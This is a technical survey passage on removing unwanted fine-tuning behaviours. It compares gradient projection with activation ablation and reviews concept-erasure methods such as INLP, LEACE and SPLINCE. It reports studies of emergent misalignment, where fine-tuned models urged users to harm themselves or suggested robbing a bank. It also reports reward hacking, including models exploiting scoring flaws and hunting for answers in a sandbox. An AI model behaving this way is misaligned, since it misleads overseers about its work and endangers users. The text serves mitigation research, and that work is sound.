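# Removing unwanted behaviors from training gradients compared with removing them from activations

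## Two places to intervene: the gradient and the activations

Fine-tuning trains an already trained language model further on a smaller set of examples, chosen to teach it a particular skill such as writing code or answering medical questions. The examples usually have other things in common too, which may include a tone, a political slant or a habit of cutting corners, and training strengthens whatever helps the model reproduce them, wanted or not. Developers can try to clean the data or repair the reward. They can also delete a direction from the activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes an input, or delete a component from the gradient, the correction that training applies to the network's weights. The formulas for these two deletions look almost the same, but they produce different models.

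### Two cases of unwanted learning

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) describe the first case in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code, and the model then sometimes told users to electrocute themselves and argued for the eradication of humanity. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the original model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48, and that the effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. Other kinds of bad data can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues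 trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, and when they asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

Reward hacking means earning a high training reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. It arises in reinforcement learning, where training reinforces whichever of a model's answers score well. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A model earns 1 point for naming the color of a banana and, through a flaw in the scoring, another 0.1 for a word like "actually", so "a banana is actually yellow" scores higher than the plain answer. Real loopholes do more harm. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with an exploitable flaw.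 Its reward climbed to about 0.9 within about 50 steps, while its score on problems without the flaw peaked near 0.5 and had fallen to zero after two passes through the data. Larger models behave similarly. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models hard repair tasks in a sandbox that contained no copy of the answer, and nearly every model searched for one anyway.

### Weights, activations and the gradient

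A neural network is a chain of layers. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies a vector x by a matrix of weights W and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. The vectors that the layers compute are called activations, and they change with each input while the weights stay the same. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, all the layers are connected by a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. In the 14-billion-parameter model that Nadaf studied, the residual stream is 5,120 numbers wide and runs through 48 layers.

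Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. Textbooks often use half the squared difference between the prediction and the target. Language models mostly use a loss based on the probability they assigned to the correct next word or word fragment. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, computes a new gradient, and repeats.

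Fine-tuning often leaves W unchanged. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead learns an addition to W, which is the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. Their shared inner dimension is called the rank. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, which holds about 26 million weights, an addition of rank 32 has only about 328,000 trainable numbers.

The gradient of a single layer has a simple form, and it explains most of how the two remedies relate. Write z = Wx for the layer's output before the nonlinear function, and δ for the error signal, the vector that records how fast the loss rises as each entry of z rises. The weight W_jk multiplies the input entry x_k and affects only the output entry z_j. Raise that weight by a tiny amount ε, and z_j rises by ε·x_k, so the loss rises by δ_j·x_k·ε. The entry of the gradient in row j and column k is therefore δ_j·x_k, and the whole matrix is the outer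 product of the error signal and the input:

G = δxᵀ

*Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (Alasmary, 2026) derives this result one application of the chain rule at a time, and *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) proves it in a few lines. For a batch of several examples, the gradient is the sum of their outer products. A weight therefore changes only if its output contributed to the error and its input was nonzero.

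### The two projections

Suppose a behavior corresponds to a direction in activation space, given by a vector u of length 1. For an activation h, the inner product h·u measures how far h points along u. Projecting u out subtracts exactly that much:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

For example, if h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), then h·u = 2. Subtracting the component of h along u gives h′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), whose inner product with u is zero. The subtraction doesn't change anything perpendicular to u. Applying this step to a network's activations is called activation ablation, and a developer can do it during training, when the model is in use, or both.

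Removing a direction at a single layer is usually not enough, because later layers can write the deleted component back into the residual stream. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) therefore projected the same direction out at all 80 layers of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The direction was associated with a mild habit of answering certain awkward requests with a clarifying question. Ablating it cut the habit from 21 of 50 test prompts to 9, whereas ablating a random direction left it at 19. The choice of direction therefore mattered, but the habit did not disappear entirely. Theorems about concept erasure address the stricter question of whether removing a direction also removes all trace of a concept.

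The gradient of a weight matrix is itself a matrix, so the thing to remove from it is a matrix D. The inner product ⟨g,D⟩ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and sums the products, and D has unit norm, meaning that its squared entries sum to 1. Gradient projection replaces g with

g′ = g − ⟨g,D⟩D

before the weights move. What is left has no component along D. With plain gradient descent, ⟨W,D⟩ therefore keeps the value it had before fine-tuning, however long training goes on. The pretrained weights may already have a large component along D, and they keep it.

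Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, use a D of the form abᵀ, where b is a direction in the layer's input and a is a direction in its output, with a separate pair for each matrix that LoRA modifies. They argue that deleting a direction from the activations is needlessly aggressive, because the problem is a link that the training data created between the task and some other factor, and that factor may have had legitimate uses in the pretrained model.

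Both formulas assume that the behavior has a direction and that someone has found it. Researchers disagree about this for emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" direction in GPT-4o. Adding it to the activations of the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that any such direction is general. They took the misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and ablated it in a copy trained on bad medical advice, and the second model became more misaligned. The effect may also depend on superficial details, since the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) were sensitive to the length of the training responses. A direction estimated on one dataset is therefore unreliable on another until someone has tested it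 there.

### Ablation during training changes the gradient too

It would be natural to think of the two remedies as acting on separate things. The outer product shows that they overlap. Suppose that a layer reads the residual stream and that training runs with u projected out of its input. The input is now x′, with x′·u = 0, and the gradient becomes

G′ = δ′x′ᵀ

Multiplying this by u gives δ′(x′·u) = 0, so no update can change how the layer responds to u, because u never reaches it. (This is approximate in most transformers, which also rescale the vector before a layer reads it.) Similarly, in the backward pass, a layer that writes into the stream just before the projection gets an error signal with u removed, since a change along u at that point has no effect downstream. Training therefore doesn't push that layer to write more or less of u.

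Ablating a direction from a layer's input during training also projects the gradient, and it removes much more than the single-matrix formula does. For a gradient δxᵀ and D = abᵀ, the inner product is (δ·a)(x·b), so the single-matrix projection removes something only when the input has a component along b and the error has a component along a. The layer can still learn to map b to outputs orthogonal to a. In a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, the single-matrix projection rules out one dimension of possible change, whereas ablating a direction from the input rules out 5,120.

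Removing u from the activations also changes the error signal, which is why the formula above has δ′ in place of δ. Without u, the model makes different predictions and therefore different mistakes, and the remaining weights have to make up for what u contributed. Gradient projection restricts only the update, so the model still makes its predictions with every feature available.

Neither remedy has consistently worked better on actual language models. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues got better results from gradient projection, while Nadaf found that it had no effect in a setting where ablation during training prevented the misalignment. A model with two weights is small enough to show how the outcomes can differ.

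### A model with two weights

Let a model predict

ŷ = w_t·t + w_s·s

Here t stands for the intended skill and s for a trait that happens to accompany it in the data, such as the malicious intent behind insecure code. Every training example has t = s = 1 and a target of 2. The starting weights (w_t, w_s) are (0, 0.5), so the model already uses s somewhat before fine-tuning. With squared loss, the error signal is δ = ŷ − 2 and the gradient is (δ·t, δ·s).

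In ordinary training, the first prediction is 0.5, the error signal is −1.5 and the gradient is (−1.5, −1.5). The two gradient entries are equal at every step because t and s are always equal. Each weight therefore increases by 0.75, half of the missing 1.5, and training ends at (0.75, 1.25).

Gradient projection on w_s uses D = (0, 1). The first prediction and the error signal are the same as before, but the projected gradient is (−1.5, 0). Because w_s does not change, w_t must supply the whole 1.5, and training ends at (1.5, 0.5).

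Ablation sets s to zero throughout training. The first prediction is then 0 and the error signal is −2, so the gradient is (−2, 0). Its second entry is zero, as under gradient projection. Its first entry is larger in magnitude because s no longer contributes 0.5 to the prediction, and w_t must make up the difference. Training ends at (2, 0.5).

All three models fit the training data under their training conditions. They behave differently from one another on inputs where t and s differ, and when the ablation stops.

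| Training, and treatment at use | Weights (w_t, w_s) | Output on (1,1) | Output on (1,0) | Output on (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary training | (0.75, 1.25) | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Ordinary training, s set to zero at use only | (0.75, 1.25) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Gradient projection | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Ablation in training, kept at use | (2, 0.5) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
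| Ablation in training, lifted at use | (2, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

The input (0,1) has the trait without the task, like an everyday question put to a model that has learned to write insecure code. Ordinary training raises the response to this input from 0.5 to 1.25, while gradient projection leaves it at 0.5. Ablation reduces the response to zero, but it returns to 0.5 when the developer removes the ablation, because training did not change w_s.

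If 2 is the right answer on (1,0), the task without the trait, ablating s during training does best. Gradient projection reaches only 1.5 there, because the model still relies on s for the last 0.5 and has nothing to replace it when s is absent. However, lifting the ablation after training makes the output on the training example overshoot to 2.5, because w_t has grown large enough to produce 2 alone and the original 0.5 from s is added back. Ablating s only at use, after ordinary training, makes the output on the training example too low. It drops to 0.75 because the model loses the 1.25 that s contributes by then, 0.5 from before fine-tuning and 0.75 from training.

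The right remedy depends on whether s belongs in the true rule. If the true rule is 2t, s should have no weight, and ablation that stays in place when the model is used gets all three inputs right. If the true rule is 1.5t + 0.5s, the starting weight on s was correct, and gradient projection gets all three right. The training data cannot show which rule is true, because t equals s in every example and any two weights that sum to 2 fit perfectly. A developer needs other information to choose between the remedies.

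Ablation prevents the model from using a feature while the ablation is applied, even in ways the model learned before fine-tuning. Gradient projection lets the model keep using the feature but prevents training from making the model rely on it more.

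## Erasing a concept from activations: guarantees and leaks

In the two-weight model, the unwanted trait had its own coordinate, and setting that coordinate to zero removed the trait completely. The coordinates of real activations aren't labeled, and information about one trait may lie along many directions. Concept erasure deals with this by transforming activations so that a stated class of predictors cannot recover a concept from them. Most of the research comes from work on fairness, where the concept is usually a person's gender or race and the test is whether a newly trained classifier can still predict it. The same mathematics applies to an unwanted behavior if someone can label examples with and without it.

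### From INLP to R-LACE

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP first trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from the inner product of an activation with a weight vector w. Projecting w out of every activation makes this classifier useless, but a new one can often predict the concept from another direction. INLP then trains a second classifier on the projected activations, projects out its weight vector too, and repeats this until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common class.

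The main test was whether a linear classifier could tell if a word leaned male or female from its GloVe vector, a list of numbers that represents the word. The classifier's accuracy fell from 100% before erasure to 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP. Ten rounds of INLP, which learns the directions it removes, reduced accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", left it at 80.7%.

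INLP often deletes far more than it needs to. For example, suppose an activation has two uncorrelated coordinates, x₁ and x₂, with mean zero and variances 4 and 16. The concept z is +1 or −1 equally often and has covariance 1 with each coordinate, so the covariance vector is (1, 1). A least-squares predictor of z divides each covariance by the coordinate's variance, which gives weights proportional to (4, 1). Projecting out (4, 1) changes the covariance vector to (−3/17, 12/17). Since this isn't zero, INLP needs a second round, which deletes the only dimension left. Projecting out (1, 1) would have removed all the covariance in one step.

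Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, proved that the covariance direction is the right one to remove in linear regression. They had no formula for what to remove in classification, so they set up a game between two players. One chooses a linear predictor's weights to lower its loss, and the other chooses a projection of fixed rank to raise it. Their method, R-LACE, alternates gradient steps between the players. It also lets the second player use weighted averages of projections, which makes the problem convex for each player.

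They tested both methods on BERT, an earlier language model, using short biographies labeled by gender and profession. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.52% of the time.

| Erasure applied to BERT's activations | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.32% | 79.14% |
| INLP | 1 | 98.98% | 79.09% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.21% | 71.94% |
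| R-LACE | 1 | 52.48% | 78.86% |

Removing a single direction was enough to prevent linear classifiers from detecting gender, and it hardly affected task performance. Removing a hundred directions with INLP lowered accuracy by about seven points.

### LEACE and the covariance theorem

R-LACE still has to search for its projection. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) instead derived a formula for making activations linearly guard a concept. Activations x linearly guard a concept if, for every loss that is convex in the prediction, no predictor of the form b + Ax has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. These losses include squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models.

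Their theorem is that linear guardedness holds exactly when every coordinate of the activation x has zero covariance with every coordinate of the concept label z. Here z has one entry per class, equal to 1 for the example's own class and 0 otherwise. For coordinate i and class j,

Cov(x_i, z_j) = P(class j) · (E[x_i | class j] − E[x_i])

so zero covariance means that every class has the same average activation. In that case, Jensen's inequality says that a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class average. Since all the classes share one average, the predictor cannot beat a constant.

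The other half of the proof follows from the outer-product formula for gradients. Under cross-entropy, the best constant predictor outputs the class frequencies p, and its error signal is p − z. The average gradient for its weights is therefore

E[(p − z)xᵀ] = −Cov(z, x)

If this gradient is nonzero, a small step against it produces a linear predictor with lower loss than the constant predictor, so the activations did not guard the concept.

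An eraser of the form r(x) = Px + b turns the covariance matrix Σ_xz into PΣ_xz. It achieves linear guardedness exactly when PΣ_xz = 0, a condition that many matrices P satisfy. LEACE chooses the one that changes the activations least:

r(x) = x − Σ_x^{1/2} Q Σ_x^{−1/2} (x − μ)

μ is the mean activation and Σ_x is the activations' covariance matrix. The factor Σ_x^{−1/2} whitens the activations, so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions correlate. If some direction has no variance, LEACE uses a pseudoinverse instead. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the columns of Σ_x^{−1/2}Σ_xz, which are the whitened directions that covary with the concept. The remaining factor undoes the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from x.

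In the two-coordinate example, the formula becomes

r(x) = x − ((4x₁ + x₂)/5) · (1, 1)

LEACE subtracts a multiple of (1, 1), the covariance direction, and estimates that multiple mainly from the less noisy coordinate. The average squared change is 6.4. Ordinary projection along (1, 1) subtracts ((x₁ + x₂)/2) · (1, 1), and its average squared change is 10.

Among affine maps that achieve linear guardedness, LEACE moves the data the least, measured by average squared distance. The same map is optimal for every inner product used to define distance. It can still move a particular activation further than ordinary projection would. For example, LEACE moves (1, −1), which ordinary projection leaves unchanged.

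Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that the ordinary ablation formula, h − (h·u)u, is the same as LEACE when u points along the difference between the two class averages and the activations have mean zero and an identity covariance matrix. Otherwise, ablating this direction still achieves linear guardedness but changes the activations more than necessary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) had already found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that one such projection guarded word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. Ablating a direction taken from a classifier's weights does not guarantee linear guardedness, as the (4, 1) direction in the example shows.

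Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's representations of biographies. It reduced linear prediction of gender to chance and ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. Profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between men and women in the classifier's success at recognizing each profession, measured as a root mean square over professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

They then erased part of speech from BERT, one layer at a time. INLP deleted 360 dimensions in 20 rounds without fully hiding the concept from linear classifiers, while LEACE hid it by deleting 17. The choice of method changed the conclusion about where BERT uses part of speech. The damage to word prediction peaked at layer 6 with INLP, but with LEACE it stayed mild until layer 8 and peaked at layer 11, which suggests that the earlier peak came from INLP removing other information along with part of speech.

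Finally, they applied LEACE at every layer of Meta's LLaMA models and of Pythia, a family of open models. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA needed 0.62 bits to predict each byte of text, and erasing random subspaces of equal rank left this unchanged. Erasing part of speech with LEACE raised it to 1.96. SAL, an older eraser without the whitening step, raised it to 3.16, worse than the 2.90 achievable from word frequencies alone. LEACE makes the smallest possible edit at each layer, but it can still ruin a model that depends on the erased concept. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia went from 0.62 to 3.20, against 2.66 for word frequencies.

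### What nonlinear predictors can still read

Zero covariance rules out only linear dependence. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are independent and each equals +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the concept is their product.

| x₁ | x₂ | Concept z = x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |

The average activation is (0, 0) for both values of z. The covariance between x₁ and z is E[x₁ · x₁x₂] = E[x₂] = 0, and the same holds for x₂. The activations already guard z linearly, so LEACE has nothing to remove and returns them unchanged. Yet |x₁ + x₂| − 1 equals z on every row. A network can compute this exactly with one hidden layer of two rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero.

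The example also shows that the guarantee covers loss but not accuracy. A linear rule that answers +1 only when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1 is right on three of the four rows, while a constant predictor is right on two. Linear guardedness in the LEACE sense allows this because no linear predictor has a lower convex loss than the best constant predictor.

Real activations leak in this way too. After INLP had reduced linear classifiers to chance on word vectors, a network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel did no better than chance on the same vectors, so the failure of one nonlinear classifier is weak evidence that the information is gone. After R-LACE, both classifiers exceeded 90% accuracy. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues therefore advised feeding linearly erased activations only to linear classifiers, such as a network's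 last layer. Activations in the middle layers of a transformer don't meet this condition, because later layers process them nonlinearly.

### When the concept and the task are correlated

Erasing a concept also removes task information that is correlated with it. *Null It Out* tested this on tweets by varying how strongly dialect predicted sentiment. When half the happy tweets were in African American English, INLP lowered the accuracy of sentiment prediction only from 76% to 75%. When 80% were, INLP lowered accuracy from 84% to 67% and shrank the gap between dialect groups in recognizing the correct sentiment from 0.45 to 0.15. Some of the lost accuracy had probably come from using dialect as a shortcut, which the erasure was meant to prevent.

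*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, a method meant to protect the task explicitly. It keeps LEACE's condition PΣ_xz = 0, which makes the covariance with the concept zero, and adds PΣ_xy = Σ_xy, which leaves the covariance with the task label y unchanged. Like LEACE, SPLINCE has a closed form and uses the map with the smallest average change among those that meet its conditions.

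Suppose the activations in the two-coordinate example have covariance (0, 1) with the task, so only x₂ covaries with it. LEACE changes this covariance to (−0.2, 0.8). SPLINCE keeps it at (0, 1) by subtracting x₁ · (1, 1), which leaves (0, x₂ − x₁). This requires estimating the concept from x₁ alone, which raises the average squared change to the activations from 6.4 with LEACE to 8.

Retraining can remove this advantage. Holstege and colleagues proved that SPLINCE and LEACE lead to identical predictions if a developer refits a linear classifier without regularization after erasure. Both methods delete the same directions, so an invertible linear map connects their outputs, and the refitted weights compensate for the difference. The choice between them matters when the next layer stays frozen or when its training penalizes large weights.

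Holstege and colleagues tested the frozen case in language models by applying the erasers to the last layer of several Llama models. They aimed to remove gender stereotypes about professions, such as the link between "nurse" and women, while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". Before erasure, each unit of stereotype score in Llama 2 7B multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59, and each unit of factual score multiplied them by 15.71. LEACE changed these factors to 0.85 and 12.14, and SPLINCE to 0.79 and 24.27. A factor of 1 means no influence, so both erasers nearly removed the stereotype, but SPLINCE made the model rely on factual gender more than before. In Llama 3 8B, the factual factor fell from 19.02 to 7.68 under LEACE and 13.43 under SPLINCE. Evidently, preserving a covariance does not preserve how a model uses it. SPLINCE also sometimes failed when applied to middle layers.

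He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found a more basic conflict by testing for conditional leakage, which occurs when the concept remains readable among examples that share a task label. In their main case, the task is to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the concept to hide is whether the patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for a collapsed lung. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

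Suppose a linear score is d higher when the lung has collapsed, with or without a tube. The disease alone would raise the tube group's average score by (0.88 − 0.11)d = 0.77d relative to the other group. Linear guardedness requires the two averages to be equal, so among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube must score 0.77d lower, which reveals the tube. He et al. proved in general that when a binary task and a binary concept are associated, activations that keep a linear task signal cannot linearly guard the concept both overall and within each task group.

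*Null It Out* warned in 2020 that classifiers might be unable to recover gender across all biographies but still recover it among nurses, so it trained some of its classifiers within a single profession. He et al. turned this idea into a closed-form eraser, TC-LEACE, which removes only the covariance within each task group. The table compares it with LEACE on X-ray activations from a medical image model. The scores are AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

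| What the predictor detects | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube within diagnosis groups, linear predictor | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Chest tube within diagnosis groups, linear or neural predictor | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear predictor | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural predictor | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE passed the usual check: a linear predictor of the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. But it left considerable information about the tube within the diagnosis groups and made the disease harder to detect linearly. TC-LEACE recovered most of the lost task performance with about the same leakage, but it gives up the overall guarantee, so the tube can still be predicted through its correlation with the diagnosis.

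TC-LEACE's gain depends on a strong association between the attributes. Across 85 pairs of attributes in a dataset of celebrity faces, most of them weakly associated, its improvement did not pass the test that He and colleagues fixed in advance. Leakage was widespread. After LEACE, predictors given the task label still scored between 0.860 and 0.900 on average, depending on the image model, and most of this leakage came from nonlinear prediction.

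SPLINCE cannot avoid the conflict, because it preserves both the task signal and the overall guarantee. Making the activation completely independent of the concept does not prevent conditional leakage either. For example, if the task w and the concept z are independent random signs and the activation is their product, the activation alone carries no information about z, but anyone who also knows w can recover z exactly by multiplying the activation by w.

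In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) instead adjust the activations before erasure. They measure how much less predictable a task becomes when LEACE removes the concept, and train a transformation to reduce this interference. Applying existing erasers after the transformation raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy by an average of 21.89 points, with comparable leakage. He and colleagues' theorem still applies wherever the erasure is linearly exact and the labels remain associated.

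A skill and an unwanted trait can be extremely correlated in fine-tuning data. In the two-weight model, every training example had both, so neither label varies and an eraser cannot learn anything from the data. If the developer adds examples that lack both, the two labels are identical. LEACE would then delete the linear signal for the skill along with the trait, and SPLINCE would have no solution. The developer needs examples in which the skill and the trait occur separately.

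### Erasing nonlinear information

Linear erasure can be extended by computing many nonlinear features of an activation and erasing the concept linearly among those. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) does this by playing the R-LACE game in the feature space of a kernel, a function that computes inner products between such features without listing them. In the product example, a kernel that includes the feature x₁x₂ would expose the concept. However, this protects only against linear predictors on the chosen features, and Belrose and colleagues note that erasers fitted with one kernel generalize poorly to others. They conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form.

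Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, instead minimize the dependence between the edited activations and the concept. They measure it with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which sums the squared covariances between nonlinear features of the two. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only when the two are statistically independent. No formula gives the best eraser, so Obliviator trains a series of encoders. Each is trained to reduce HSIC with the concept while preserving dependence on the original activations and, where labels exist, on the task. Between encoders, a separate step makes the remaining task information easier to find.

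Because this procedure is gradual, Akbari and colleagues can measure task accuracy and concept recovery after every round. Making the concept harder to recover usually lowers task accuracy, though less so for more capable language models, whose activations separate concepts better. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) avoid nonlinear encoders because these may harm unrelated information. They instead learn a projection that makes the distributions of activations match across the concept's values. They describe nonlinear erasure as a largely open problem.

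*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) gives a conditional guarantee. An encoder turns the activation into a code, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the code and the concept label. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, between the code and the concept. If the code is independent of the concept and reconstruction is perfect, the code contains everything in the activation except the concept. On BERT's representations of biographies, the method preserved more accuracy at predicting profession than Obliviator did at the same level of gender leakage, even when Obliviator had access to the profession labels.

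The theorem describes a successful outcome but does not guarantee that training will reach it. It also assumes that everything worth keeping is statistically independent of the concept. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption, complete erasure and complete preservation may be incompatible. In their simulations, however, performance declined gradually as dependence increased. The assumption fails on fine-tuning data that link a skill to an unwanted trait.

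Nonlinear methods are also harder to use inside a language model. LEACE returns an ordinary activation, and because it is an affine map, a developer can often merge it into a neighboring weight matrix. A nonlinear encoder outputs a code that the pretrained layers were not trained to process. The decoder of Simai and colleagues could solve this problem by decoding every code with the same concept label. The output would have the same format as the original activations and could not contain more information about the concept than the code did.

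### What the guarantee covers once the weights change

LEACE's guarantee applies to the means and covariances of the data used to fit it, and these differ slightly in new samples even when the weights are fixed. On the celebrity faces, linear predictors without the task label scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and between 0.538 and 0.554 on new data. Erasing a concept at one layer also changes the activations at every later layer, so Belrose and colleagues had to fit their erasers from the first layer to the last.

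Training also changes the activations. Suppose fine-tuning moves the covariance vector in the two-coordinate example from (1, 1) to (1, 2) while the eraser stays fixed. After erasure, the covariance is (−0.2, 0.8), and a linear predictor can predict the concept again. The eraser still sets 4x₁ + x₂ to zero in every activation, but that combination no longer contains all the linear information about the concept.

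When an eraser deletes one direction from the activations, earlier layers still receive an error signal along all the other directions. If the concept helps the model fit its training data, gradient descent can push those layers to represent it along directions the eraser does not remove. Ablating a fixed direction from the activations during fine-tuning has the same limitation.

Refitting LEACE after each update would restore zero covariance on the current sample, but training might then encode the concept nonlinearly, as in the product example. Belrose and colleagues left this question open. An experiment with a different method gives reason for concern. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict professions while also training it to defeat a classifier that predicted gender. By the end of training, that classifier's accuracy was close to chance, but new classifiers recovered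 gender from the finished model with more than 99% accuracy.

Retraining can bring back biased behavior even when the erased activations stay fixed. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on BERT's erased activations, its accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, and the gap between men and women widened from 0.084 to 0.158. This can happen because linear guardedness equalizes average scores across the whole dataset, while the gap depends on scores within each profession.

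## Finding the component of the gradient to remove

Erasing a concept from activations requires a direction in activation space, but gradient projection requires a matrix D for every weight matrix that training changes, which is harder to find. To find D, a developer can convert an activation direction into a weight direction, differentiate a loss that measures the behavior, compare the gradients of good and bad examples, or fine-tune once without protection and examine what changed. Only the last method works when nobody knows the unwanted behavior in advance.

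### From an activation direction to a weight direction

The simplest activation direction is the average activation on responses that show the behavior minus the average on responses that don't. This requires labeled responses, and the two groups may differ in topic or wording as well as in behavior. Nadaf avoided these differences in topic and wording by running the model on the same response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described a cautious speaker. The leading directions of the activation differences formed a subspace of at most four dimensions at each of three layers.

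The obvious way to convert an activation direction u into a gradient component to remove is to treat u as an output direction and replace the gradient G with G − u(uᵀG), so that no update increases the matrix's output along u. Nadaf's unsuccessful gradient projection used this method with all the directions from the three layers. In models that were already misaligned, these directions contained only about 0.3% of the weight change, while a random 12-dimensional subspace would contain about 0.2%.

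The conversion fails because a weight matrix also affects the behavior through the layers that come after it. Suppose the strength of the behavior is r = u·h, where h is the activation at some later layer. Let J be the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in h for a small change in the earlier layer's output. By the outer-product formula, the gradient of r for the earlier layer's weights is

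(Jᵀu)xᵀ

The output direction to block is therefore Jᵀu, which matches u only if the layers in between don't change the component along u. For example, suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and a later layer adds three times the first coordinate to the second. If the behavior depends on the second coordinate, then u = (0, 1) and Jᵀu = (3, 1). Changing the earlier layer's output by (3, 1) raises the second coordinate by 3·3 + 1 = 10. Projecting u out of this change leaves (3, 0), which still raises the second coordinate by 9.

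Nadaf identified the gradient of r as the right thing to test but did not compute it. Computing it would take one backward pass per prompt. The gradient varies with the prompt and the current weights, so a developer would have to average it over many prompts and probably recompute it during training.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found a similar mismatch in an even simpler case. They made a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model misaligned with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, which can add only multiples of one vector to the residual stream. That vector had a cosine similarity of 0.04 with the mean-difference direction for misalignment at the same layer. Two random vectors with the same number of dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01 in absolute value.

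Removing the mean-difference direction from the adapter's output vector cut misalignment by 30%. The direction's cosine with that vector was only 0.04, so the deleted component made up just 0.16% of the vector's squared length. The direction was therefore clearly relevant, but most of the misalignment came from the rest of the vector. Removing the direction from the residual stream at the same layer cut misalignment by 76%, and removing it at every layer cut it by 98%.

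Soligo and colleagues suggest that the two vectors may share a small relevant component and otherwise consist mostly of noise, or that they may differ where they enter the network but have similar effects later on. When the vectors were added separately, the changes they caused in later layers' activations had a cosine similarity of 0.42, which supports the second explanation. Part of the gap between 30% and 76% may also arise because only the residual-stream ablation removes the original weights' output along the direction.

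This experiment edited the adapter after training. If the same direction had been removed from the gradient throughout training, the adapter could have compensated by growing along other directions, so gradient projection might have achieved less than the 30% reduction.

### Differentiating the behavior itself

If a differentiable loss B measures the behavior, its gradient ∇B is already a direction in weight space. A small update Δθ changes B by about ⟨∇B, Δθ⟩, so an update orthogonal to ∇B leaves the behavior unchanged to first order. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses this principle to protect general skills rather than to block an unwanted behavior, and combines gradients from several small datasets into a low-rank subspace.

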